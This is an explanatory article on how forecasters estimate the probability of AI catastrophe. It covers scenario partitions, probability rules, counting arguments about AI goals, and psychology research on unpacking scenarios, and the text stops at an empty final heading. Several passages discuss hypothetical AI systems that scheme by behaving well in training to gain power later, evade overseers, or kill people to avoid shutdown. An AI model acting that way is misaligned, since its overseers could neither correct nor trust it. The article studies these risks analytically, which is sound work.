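# Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe: what happens when forecasters count scenarios

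## What does a probability of AI catastrophe measure, and how does it differ from a list of scenarios?

A probability of AI catastrophe is a numerical estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will kill everyone, or do harm on a similar scale, usually by a certain date. AI researchers had exchanged such estimates for years, mostly among themselves, before the public took notice in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), publicly agreed and gave a figure: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad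 outcomes)", possibly within a few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) carried all three posts, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's had more than 110 million views.

The next day the BBC programme Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, about the figure. Hinton thought 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes both remarks and agrees with the second. Hinton also called a figure of 1% foolish, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). These remarks are in slight tension, because if nobody knows how to make the estimate, it is not obvious what rules out 1%. Hinton probably means that the evidence is good enough to rule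 out very small numbers but not to choose among larger ones.

Other people objected to giving any number at all. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argued that the 10% makes a claim with no data behind it sound scientific and authoritative. Wright (2026) made the same complaint in the title of *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*. Later that month Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in a podcast interview that Hinton's own estimate of 10% to 20% was "not grounded on science", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions*.

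P(doom) is short for "probability of doom". The oldest known use seems to be a 2010 forum comment by Tim Tyler, who claims to have started using the term in about 2009. He argued that an organisation seeking donations to save the world is a poor source for one's p(DOOM). Critics of Anthropic made much the same point in 2026, when the company was weeks from selling shares to the public. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the term in a written discussion in late 2021, perhaps independently, and it caught on after the release of ChatGPT a year later.

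### A degree of belief

The 10% is a subjective probability. It measures how strongly a person believes that something will happen, on a scale from 0 (certain that it will not) to 1 (certain that it will). It cannot be a frequency, like the share of houses that burn down each year, because Huang is right that nobody has a sample of civilisations that built very powerful AI from which to count the ones that died.

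The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, tied this idea to betting. If a ticket pays £100 when an event happens and nothing otherwise, someone who gives the event a probability of 10% considers £10 a fair price, whether buying or selling. Nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct, but a comparison can express the same probability without any payment. A forecaster can be asked whether AI is more likely to kill everyone within ten years than a blind draw from an urn of ten red balls and ninety white ones is to give a red ball. Hubinger's post implies that AI killing everyone is more likely.

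On this reading, two people can look at the same evidence and state different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake. Huang's complaint must then be that the belief rests on poor evidence. That is fair, and Hinton had more or less conceded it in August when he told CNN that such figures are a "wild guess". But poor evidence is just as much a problem for someone who says 0.1%, or who gives no number and acts as if there were no risk.

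Hinton replied in October that the estimate indicated a serious risk and was not a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Whether the true figure is 8% or 15% makes no difference to that decision. But the comparison assumes that people give up little by staying off the bus, which is a large part of what Huang disputes.

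The usual test of whether to trust a person's probabilities is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about one in ten of the events given 10% occurs. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, so it can't be judged from a single probability.

### Which event the number is about

The outcome is the event whose probability someone asks for. Harford, drawing on the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's work, says a usable forecast needs an objective measure of what counts and a deadline. Discussions of p(doom) often include neither. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

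Hinton's range of 10% to 20% has been reported as the probability of three different events. Constantin gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Scribner's report of the Huang interview gives it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse. In April 2025, Nolan (2025) reported on an earlier interview in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* and gave it as the chance that AI takes control from humans. There is no reason why one range should fit all three events.

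Three outcomes matter most in what follows:

- **Extinction**: no human being is left alive.
- **Permanent disempowerment**: humanity loses control over its own future and never gets it back. People may go on living, possibly in comfort.
- **The death of at least 10% of humanity**: something over 800 million people at the present population.

Extinction is a special case of the 10% outcome, because if everyone dies then a tenth of humanity has died too. A consistent forecaster therefore cannot give extinction the higher probability. Disempowerment does not fit into this order, because an AI system could take control and leave everybody alive, and a terrorist with AI help could release a virus that kills a billion people while human governments stay in charge.

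Moving the deadline later can also only raise a probability or leave it unchanged, since anything that happens by 2036 has also happened by 2050. Together, these two facts sometimes make it possible to compare forecasts that answer different questions. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Hubinger's figure is above 10% for a worse outcome by a date earlier than 2050, so differences in definitions cannot explain the disagreement.

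More often, a change of wording distorts the estimate. Shendruk restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which cuts ten years to about four. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 4% over the first four. If the danger were concentrated in the later years, as one would expect when it comes from systems that do not exist yet, the chance by 2030 would be even lower.

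### Scenarios, partitions and the residual

A scenario is one particular course of events that ends in catastrophe or avoids it. In one scenario, engineers lose control of a system that is improving itself, and it kills everyone to avoid being shut down. In another, governments agree to stop development in 2029 and no catastrophe occurs.

People can give an outcome a probability without naming any scenario, as Hubinger did in a post. According to GDN Online, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", worried about later ones that might improve themselves, and did not spell out how humans would be wiped out. That is not illogical, but it leaves a sceptic with little to examine. It is just as common to list scenarios without probabilities. Press accounts in September listed ways AI could kill people (engineered viruses, attacks on infrastructure, systems that evade their overseers)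 and mostly gave no probability for any of them.

To get from scenarios to the probability of an outcome, a forecaster needs to know how the scenarios fit together. The cleanest arrangement is a partition, a division of all possibilities into cases that do not overlap and leave nothing out. For the outcome "AI kills everyone by 2036" one partition would be:

1. An AI system acting against its developers' wishes kills everyone.
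2. People deliberately use AI to kill everyone.
3. AI leads to everyone's death in some other way.
4. AI does not kill everyone by 2036.

Exactly one of these cases will turn out true, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. The third case, the residual, covers everything else. It is easy to forget and hard to estimate because it consists of what the forecaster has not thought of. Without it, the listed scenarios give only a minimum probability for the outcome.

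The boundaries between cases also need careful definition. Suppose a terrorist group launches an AI agent to attack one country, but the agent escapes the group's control and attacks every country. This scenario could belong to the first case or the second. If a forecaster counts it under both, the cases overlap and no longer form a partition.

### Adding and multiplying

When scenarios are disjoint, meaning no two can both happen, their probabilities add. If the first case above has a probability of 4%, the second 2% and the third 1%, the outcome has a probability of 7%.

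The rule that probabilities of disjoint scenarios add is more than a convention, because someone whose ticket prices break it can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose A and B are disjoint, and someone prices a £100 ticket on A at £4, one on B at £3, and one on "A or B" at only £5. A dealer can sell this person the two separate tickets for £7 and buy the combined ticket from them for £5. If A or B happens, the person collects £100 and owes £100, and if neither happens, no ticket pays. Either way, the person loses £2, and the dealer needs no knowledge of AI to arrange this. Probabilities are called coherent when they obey the rules of probability and so prevent such a guaranteed loss.

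Scenarios that overlap need more care, because a plain sum counts the shared part twice. For two of them the exact rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If scenario A has a probability of 6% and scenario B has a probability of 4%, the probability that at least one occurs is 10% if they never occur together, 6% if B occurs only when A does, and otherwise somewhere in between. For a list of any length, the probability that at least one scenario occurs is at least the largest single probability and at most the sum of the probabilities, capped at 100%.

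These bounds can be far apart. Scribner's explainer on p(doom) reproduces results from an expert survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The survey covered catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030, a much lower bar than extinction. The estimates were 21.5% for harm from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information. These categories surely overlap, since a system with dangerous capabilities might well carry out a cyberattack. A person who accepted all three estimates could put the chance of at least one such catastrophe anywhere from 21.5% to 55.3%. To narrow that range, they would have to estimate how often the harms occur together.

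A single scenario usually has several steps, and for steps the rule is multiplication. It relies on conditional probability, the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in the week of the dispute, gave a chain of this form in remarks quoted by Axios. If developers build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without more robust alignment, Christiano expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and if that happens, "most people could die". Christiano gave no probabilities, so the ones here are invented. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone builds such a system by 2036, a 75% chance that humanity then loses control permanently, and a 30% chance that most people die once control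 is lost. The chance of permanent disempowerment by this route is 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%, and the chance of mass death is 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%. Two people who agree on all these estimates could still report different probabilities of doom, 30% if they count disempowerment and 9% if they count only deaths.

The word "given" matters. Suppose loss of control can happen only through such a system. Its overall probability, including futures in which nobody builds one, is then 30%. Multiplying that by 40% gives 12% for disempowerment, but the right answer is 30%, because the 30% already accounts for the chance that nobody builds the system. The product also covers only one route to mass death, so the probabilities of the other routes must be added.

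### Why a count is not a probability

None of these rules mentions the number of scenarios. It is tempting all the same to think that an outcome with many routes leading to it must be likely, or that a future with many ways to go well must be fairly safe. Compare three lists of disjoint scenarios, again with invented figures:

| List | Number of scenarios | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
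| Ten unlikely scenarios | 10 | 0.5% | 5% |
| One fairly likely scenario | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| The same likely scenario, cut into ten | 10 | 2% on average | 20% |

The single scenario in the second row is four times as probable as the ten in the first row put together. The third row splits that single scenario, "an AI system escapes control and kills everyone", according to which of ten companies built the system. This makes the list ten times as long but leaves the risk unchanged. A forecaster could also split each entry by year, which over ten years would make a hundred scenarios with the same total probability of 20%.

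The same goes for good outcomes. Someone who lists fifteen ways humanity could avoid disaster and three ways it could suffer one has not shown that the odds are five to one in humanity's favour. That would follow only if the eighteen entries were mutually exclusive, covered every possibility and were equally probable.

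## Why do some forecasters reason by counting scenarios?

Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to count, so they need another starting point, and a list of scenarios is usually the easiest to find. Engineers look for danger in much the same way. Before a new aircraft flies, its designers list the parts that could fail and trace the consequences of each failure. They don't need probabilities to do this, and the exercise is worthwhile if it reveals even one fault they can fix.

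Lists of scenarios are also useful for policy because they can show conflicts between remedies that a single figure for p(doom) hides. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers several bad futures partly because a remedy for one may make another worse. For example, restricting the most capable models to governments and other trusted parties could reduce misuse, but it would also concentrate power.

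A scenario is also easier to criticise than a bare number, because a sceptic can ask why each step should follow from the one before.

None of this makes the number of scenarios a measure of risk. Several well-known arguments come close to treating it as one, but they are better than simply counting good and bad futures.

### Many ways to fail

In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) within our lifetimes above 90%. AGI is AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people or better. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares, writing as So8res (2022), complained that people had the argument backwards because they thought catastrophe required a long series of unlikely events. Soares believes that most possible outcomes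 are ruinous and that only a narrow range of them allows survival.

The post lists what has to go right. At least one leading organisation must know how to use early AGI to keep the world from being destroyed, and must have time to do it. Researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and must do much of the work without an AGI to study. Managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure, and nobody can leak the technology to other groups. Soares leaves out deliberate misuse, so the 90% covers only AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

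A risk model is disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough to cause disaster, and conjunctive if disaster requires all of them. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Soares as its example of the disjunctive kind and notes that both kinds are simplifications, because real conditions can combine in both ways at once. A disjunctive model of disaster is also a conjunctive model of survival, because if survival requires A, B and C, the failure of any one of them is enough to cause disaster.

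A long list of requirements for survival looks alarming because the chance of meeting them all can be much lower than the chance of meeting each one. Suppose survival requires ten things to go right, each with an 80% chance. If they are independent, so that success at one is no evidence about the others, the chance that all ten go right is 0.8^10, or about 11%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 89%. But if the ten always succeed or fail together, the chance of catastrophe is only 20%.

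Soares himself raises and accepts the objection that the items are correlated. A world able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so humanity's chance of survival is higher than the product of the individual probabilities. He adds that listing more problems can never push the chance of survival below the chance of being wrong about how competent humanity will become.

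An invented example shows how much this concession changes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity becomes very competent about AI, in which case each item on the list has a 99% chance of going right. Otherwise, each has a 50% chance. The probability of survival is then about 9.1% with ten items and 8.2% with twenty. Doubling the list has hardly any effect because nearly all the chance of survival comes from the case where humanity becomes competent. So Soares mainly has to defend his low opinion of human competence, which the length of the list does little to support. His evidence for it is the American government's handling of COVID and the state of alignment research at the time.

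The list can also mislead by what it omits. A reader who posts as titotal pointed out that Soares never states the essential premise that an early AI with the wrong goals would succeed in defeating humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. His example was the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which overtook some 2,500 years of human study of the game after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and perfect information, and Bensinger conceded that the example is a strong hint but not proof. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) later gave a disjunctive argument for the premise, that an AI able to do science and engineering could outperform humans through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. That argument is about ability and doesn't by itself show that the AI would defeat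 humanity.

Humanity might survive by routes that avoid the list altogether. Soares mentions one, copying human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI, and accepts that such routes put a minimum on the chance of survival. Another reader suggested that AGI might be much further away than MIRI thinks, or that a frightening accident might lead to a huge effort at prevention. An item belongs on a list of things that must go right only if humanity would be lost without it, and that is doubtful for several of Soares's items. For example, he admits that a good enough technical solution might make up for badly run organisations.

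### Failing to imagine success

Some people arrive at a high probability of catastrophe without listing possible failures, because they look for a way to succeed and can't find one. In a 2026 essay attacking p(doom) as "a dumb meme," one writer described trying and failing to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well, without fudging or relying on a mysterious breakthrough. The writer commented, "In that sense, my P(doom) is 100%."

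The 100% is an inside view, an estimate from one's own model of how things work, before any adjustment for the possibility that the model is wrong. The writer does not believe that doom is certain, and says the figure falls a lot after allowing for ignorance. But the writer thinks the inside view is the number to use when averaging people's opinions, because if everyone has already adjusted towards everyone else, the average counts the same opinions twice.

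The better someone is at finding paths to safety, the stronger the evidence their failure to find one gives that none exists. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a workable path exists and that none does. If a path exists, they have a 30% chance of thinking of it. If none exists, they have a 5% chance of wrongly believing they have found one. They would therefore come up with nothing 70% of the time if a path exists and 95% of the time if none does, so coming up with nothing should raise their probability that no path exists from 50% to only about 58%. If they would find an existing path 95% of the time, the same failure should raise it to 95%. Probably nobody is that good at foreseeing how a whole civilisation will deal with a new technology.

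Many people cannot explain concretely, without fudging, how AI would kill everyone. If being unable to imagine success makes doom certain, then by the same reasoning their inability to imagine doom makes it impossible. Someone who can imagine neither would have to believe that doom is both certain and impossible.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had already told the kind of story that the essay's writer could not find. His story, from 2023, assumes that the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. Developers train AI systems of roughly human ability on large amounts of human text and then on human judgements of their behaviour. Karnofsky thinks danger is then likely by default, but not certain, because the systems might have no ambitious goals of their own. A few simple precautions could improve the odds. Developers might train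 some AIs to look for evidence against other AIs, search hard for inputs that provoke bad behaviour, and train systems on their own internal states to try to discourage dishonesty.

Other groups could still build dangerous systems, so the story also requires safe AIs to come into wide use first and outnumber the dangerous ones. People then use the safe AIs to develop and enforce safety standards, and the advantage grows. Karnofsky expects this to look like a "dumpster fire" from close up, as most successful human undertakings do. He mentions that nobody has set off a nuclear weapon outside a test since 1945, for "whatever reasons".

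This story depends on a good deal of luck, and Karnofsky says that readers will easily find ways for each part to fail. It answers the claim that no story exists, but it doesn't show that success is likely. Karnofsky claims only a more than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under these conditions. (Some philosophers have since based an entire estimate of the risk on survival stories.) The essay's writer could reply that the luck is the kind of fudging the exercise forbids. But the argument would then be about whether particular precautions would work, which people can investigate, rather than about what someone can imagine. Experiments on imagined scenarios give another reason for caution, since imagining an event can make it seem more probable.

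Another reason Karnofsky gives for hope is that an AI takeover is "a pretty specific event" and so should not be the default expectation. Soares thinks survival is the specific event. Both are describing the same future, and which outcome seems more specific depends on how one describes that future.

### Counting the goals an AI could have

The most common pessimistic argument in *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what speakers on both sides say about AI risk, includes a step based on counting possible goals. In 14 chains of reasoning, 12 speakers argue that a highly capable AI will pursue its own goals, that most possible goals leave no place for humans, and that catastrophe follows. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a similar idea, that there is one way to give an AI the right goal and many ways to give it a wrong one. It calls this the "Anna Karenina principle", after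 Tolstoy's remark about happy families.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, traces the counting argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. In 2008 Yudkowsky asked readers to consider all the minds that a trillion bits could specify, about two to the power of a trillion, of which human minds would be a tiny fraction. According to a later text on the same theme, a superintelligence with a randomly generated goal would do nothing that people consider worthwhile.

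That is probably true of a random goal, but nobody proposes to pick an AI's goal at random. Gyges compares the argument to the creationist one that evolution is impossible because a working protein would almost never form by chance. Creationists leave out natural selection, which keeps useful changes and discards the rest. They also leave out that working proteins resemble one another, so a small change to one often produces another. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and from data that people wrote.

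Gyges goes too far in treating the count as MIRI's whole case, because Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from an analogy with evolution. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which criticizes their work, acknowledges this but objects that the resulting theory makes no testable predictions. Other theorists have tried to replace the informal argument with proofs that AI systems will tend to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) says they turned to proofs because the informal arguments had failed to persuade opponents. Alex Turner, who wrote two such papers, now calls himself something of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments.

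A more careful version concerns scheming, where an AI performs well in training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the probability of scheming at about 25% for an AI that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals, understands its own situation and has gone through standard training on long real-world tasks. Scheming would not necessarily lead to catastrophe, since a schemer might fail or do limited harm.

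Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. An AI that does well without scheming must want something quite specific, such as the coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because collecting coins now puts it in a position to pursue that goal later. So among the possible AIs that perform well, there are more schemers than non-schemers, and, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

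Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not accept it as it stands. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but factories still build cars because they do not arrange the parts at random. Carlsmith does find a "hazy" version persuasive. In this version, there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training avoids them. Carlsmith admits that this argument is unprincipled and informal, and wonders whether spending so much time among people who take scheming seriously is what makes it appealing.

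### When a count is evidence

Forecasters who conclude that a kind of outcome is more likely because more scenarios lead to it are relying on the principle of indifference. Under this principle, one gives equal probability to cases when one has no reason to think any of them more likely than another. This works for a fair lottery because the draw is designed to give every ticket the same chance. When there is no draw, the answer depends on how one divides up the cases.

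For someone who knows nothing about a future AI's goals except that they either allow humans to survive or don't, each row of the table is a legitimate way to divide up the possibilities.

| Cases | Probability of a goal incompatible with survival |
|---|---|
| Compatible; incompatible | 1/2, or 50% |
| Compatible; incompatible through indifference; incompatible through hostility | 2/3, or 67% |
| Compatible through obedience; compatible through concern for people; compatible for some other reason; incompatible | 1/4, or 25% |

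The AI is the same in every row. A pessimist who lists many kinds of harmful goals will get a higher probability of catastrophe than an optimist who lists many kinds of harmless ones, and the principle gives no basis for choosing between their lists.

Carlsmith makes the same point with restaurants. Bob has gone out to eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If he picks a restaurant at random, he is probably eating Chinese food. But if he first decides on a cuisine, the number of restaurants matters much less, and we might give the two cuisines closer to equal probabilities.

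A count becomes useful once somebody can justify the weights. For two groups of cases, A and B,

odds of A against B = (number in A ÷ number in B) × (average probability of a case in A ÷ average probability of a case in B).

In a lottery the second ratio is 1, so the count alone determines the odds. For AI goals the second ratio depends on what training does, and it can be just as extreme as the first. Carlsmith imagines 2<sup>100</sup> scheming goals for every other goal, a ratio of about 10<sup>30</sup> to 1. If each training step could halve the odds of a schemer, 100 steps would make them even, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

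Those hundred steps help only if training selects against schemers. The comparison with cars is less reassuring here, because a factory can check whether it has built a car, while a schemer behaves well in training in order to pass the checks. Carlsmith still sees some reasons for hope. Scheming takes extra reasoning, which might reduce performance, and before an AI understands its situation well enough to scheme, training penalises any goal that makes it perform worse.

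### The argument over neural networks

The machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope thought that even the hazy version gave too much weight to counting. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they applied the same reasoning to whether neural networks overfit, a question with a known answer. A network overfits when it learns its training examples but does badly on new ones. There are far more ways to be wrong about new examples than to be right, so a counting argument predicts that networks will nearly always overfit.

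Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network's training data contained only 992 pairs with their answers. The number of functions that give the right answers for those 992 pairs and any possible sums for the rest has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions fail on new pairs, yet the trained network could add pairs that were not in its training data.

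Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. Networks can therefore represent bad solutions, often close to good ones, but ordinary training still avoids them. Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

Evan Hubinger, who later gave the 10% figure of September 2026, replied that they should have counted programs, or settings of a network's internal numbers, many of which can produce the same behaviour. A simple rule such as "continue the straight line" takes up little of a program, and the remaining space can hold anything, so a huge number of programs implement that rule. A program that stores an arbitrary answer for every new case has much less room to vary. With this way of counting, the argument no longer implies that networks overfit.

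Hubinger thus conceded that counting behaviours directly does not work. According to Turner, who sided with Belrose and Pope on this point, Hubinger also agreed that nobody understands the possible settings of a network well enough to count them effectively. So the overfitting example does not refute the repaired argument, but the argument needs a count that no one can yet carry out. It also leaves open whether the simplest goal that fits the training is the one developers want. A reader of Belrose and Pope mentioned a case in which it was not. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of a video game level, and it learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin around in a couple of per cent of the training rounds fixed the problem. That is encouraging for developers who notice such a mistake, though this game-playing program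 was not capable of scheming.

Other replies disputed the 0.1% estimate for scheming. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, agreed that the strict counting argument is very weak and the hazy one weak, but thought "no evidence" an exaggeration and the estimate overconfident. Developers might, for example, accidentally reward an AI for deceiving them, and refuting the counting arguments doesn't rule that out. Belrose answered that "no evidence" is a fair way to describe a negligible amount, and saw no need to discuss accidental rewards without a concrete proposal of how they would happen. Refuting one argument for scheming removes a reason to give it a high probability, but justifying 0.1% takes positive evidence about training. The essay is weak here because it discusses that evidence only briefly.

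Carlsmith granted that the hazy argument is not rigorous and welcomed the criticism. He wrote that if all the arguments for scheming turned out to be bogus, that would be an important update to his p(doom), but he did not think the overfitting example showed that they were. Before anyone had tested neural networks, it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously, even though the expectation turned out to be false. Even if Bob surprised us by playing golf in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, we would still have reason to guess that he ate at one of its thousand Chinese restaurants. Carlsmith also asked what should replace indifference in ordinary cases. If one of a town's thousand inhabitants is a murderer and there are no clues, most people would give each inhabitant a probability of about one in a thousand, although the murderer was not chosen at random. He agreed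 that good evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh any count.

In May 2026 a participant in a seminar on superintelligence reopened the question with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random distance from the centre along a radius and draws the chord there at right angles, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone says how to choose the chord, and the participant thinks the same is true of a "random" AI goal.

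A critic replied that the choice of method hardly matters for AI, because friendly goals get a tiny share under almost any method that does not deliberately put them in. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something as clever as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution has readily produced clever animals with legs. The author thinks nobody knows whether AI training favours harmless goals in a similar way.

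The author accepted that a count is some evidence, but weaker evidence the less it reflects how developers actually train AI. The critic offered some made-up figures in which a randomly chosen superintelligent network has a 1 in 10<sup>9999</sup> chance of being friendly. In this example, training on human text raises the chance to about 20%, and further training raises it to perhaps 50%. The critic agreed that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds.

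## How does listing scenarios change the probability people give?

The number of scenarios on a list affects the probabilities people give, even though it shouldn't under the rules of probability. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, beginning with the fault trees that engineers make. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes, which may branch again into more specific ones. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied whether people who rely on such a diagram notice what is missing from it.

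### Missing branches

The researchers chose a familiar failure, a car that won't start. One group of college students saw a tree with six named causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh branch for "all other problems". The students estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Two more groups saw trees with three of the named causes removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have grown by the total share the first group had given them.

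| Causes removed from the tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

People gave most of the removed causes' probability to the causes still in the diagram. When the diagram left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

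Experienced car mechanics did only somewhat better. Those who saw the full tree put 6% under "all other problems", while those who saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism put 21.5% there, about half of the 44.1% they should have put there.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that when they split one branch into two, the two together got a larger share than the single branch had. Adding detail without splitting branches made little difference. So the number of branches seems to matter more than the amount of detail under each.

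Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees*, tested three explanations for why people fail to account for causes left out of a fault tree. People may not think of the missing causes. They may count them under a heading that is still there, for example by putting a bad ignition under "other engine problems". Or they may trust the person who drew the tree to have named everything important, and infer that whatever is missing must be rare, which would be reasonable if a good engineer drew the tree.

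In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject came closer to the right share for "all other problems" than people who knew less, but their estimates were still too low.

Adding a residual category therefore probably won't fix an incomplete list of AI scenarios. A question that names three ways AI could kill everyone and then adds "in some other way" covers every possibility, but people will probably give the residual too low a probability because the phrase doesn't bring to mind the scenarios it includes.

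### Support theory

As a general explanation, Tversky and Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

In one study, 120 Stanford students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave it 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, giving averages of 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Replacing the description of an outcome with a list of what it contains is called unpacking. Judgements are subadditive when people give the whole a lower probability than the sum of its parts, as they did here.

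Tversky and Koehler tested whether the students had taken the wording as a hint, since a researcher who mentions heart disease presumably thinks it important. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. People had no reason to think the researchers had chosen the digit because it was a likely answer, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

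Support theory explains a judgement by comparing two hypotheses, A and B, exactly one of which is true:

judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Here s stands for support, which is how strong the evidence for a hypothesis seems to the person judging it. Support might come from data, such as a known murder rate, or from an impression, such as how much a student resembles a typical engineer. It does not have to add up the way probability does. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) uses homicide as an example. "Homicide" has no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", which has no more than the combined support of the two kinds when a person judges each separately. People who read the longer description may remember cases they had forgotten, or give more weight to cases they already had in mind.

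Suppose, to invent some figures, that a person feels 1 unit of support for an AI catastrophe and 19 units for its absence. The judged probability of catastrophe is then

1 ÷ (1 + 19) = 5%.

Now someone unpacks the catastrophe into four scenarios, each with a support of 0.6. Every scenario on its own has less support than the catastrophe had as a whole, but together they have 2.4, and the judged probability becomes

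2.4 ÷ (2.4 + 19) ≈ 11%.

If the person then goes through the good outcomes with the same care (a treaty that holds, systems that turn out easy to control, a long delay) and their support rises from 19 to 40, the result is

2.4 ÷ (2.4 + 40) ≈ 6%.

The person's answer changes depending on which outcome is described in more detail, even though they learn no new facts about AI. People who write about AI risk usually describe disasters in more detail than futures in which nothing terrible happens.

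The same formula explains why separate estimates tend to add up to more than 100%. Koehler and colleagues described university students to 115 students and staff at Stanford. Each student described was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and participants were told one course the student had taken. They gave the probability of each major in a separate question, mixed with questions about other students. Although the instructions explained that 35% for one major means 65% for the other three combined, only 7 of the 115 participants had totals of 100% or less.

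When people compare two specific possibilities, their answers usually add up to 100%, according to Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*. This suggests that people don't generally favour whatever the question names. They give too little support to alternatives hidden in a phrase such as "some other major", which gets less than its members would if the question named them. In a five-way contest, each candidate benefits when its four rivals are grouped together, so the five probabilities tend to add up to more than 100%.

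More evidence can make the problem worse. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier experiment in which people read about a murder with five possible suspects. When the story included more incriminating details about every suspect, the probabilities of guilt added up to an even higher total. Evidence that makes all five look equally guilty should not change the probabilities, because only one of them did it. AI forecasters who estimate scenarios one by one may make a similar mistake. A year of alarming news could make every scenario look more plausible, and they could raise each estimate without asking whether a higher probability for one scenario should mean a lower probability for others.

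### Search planners and political experts

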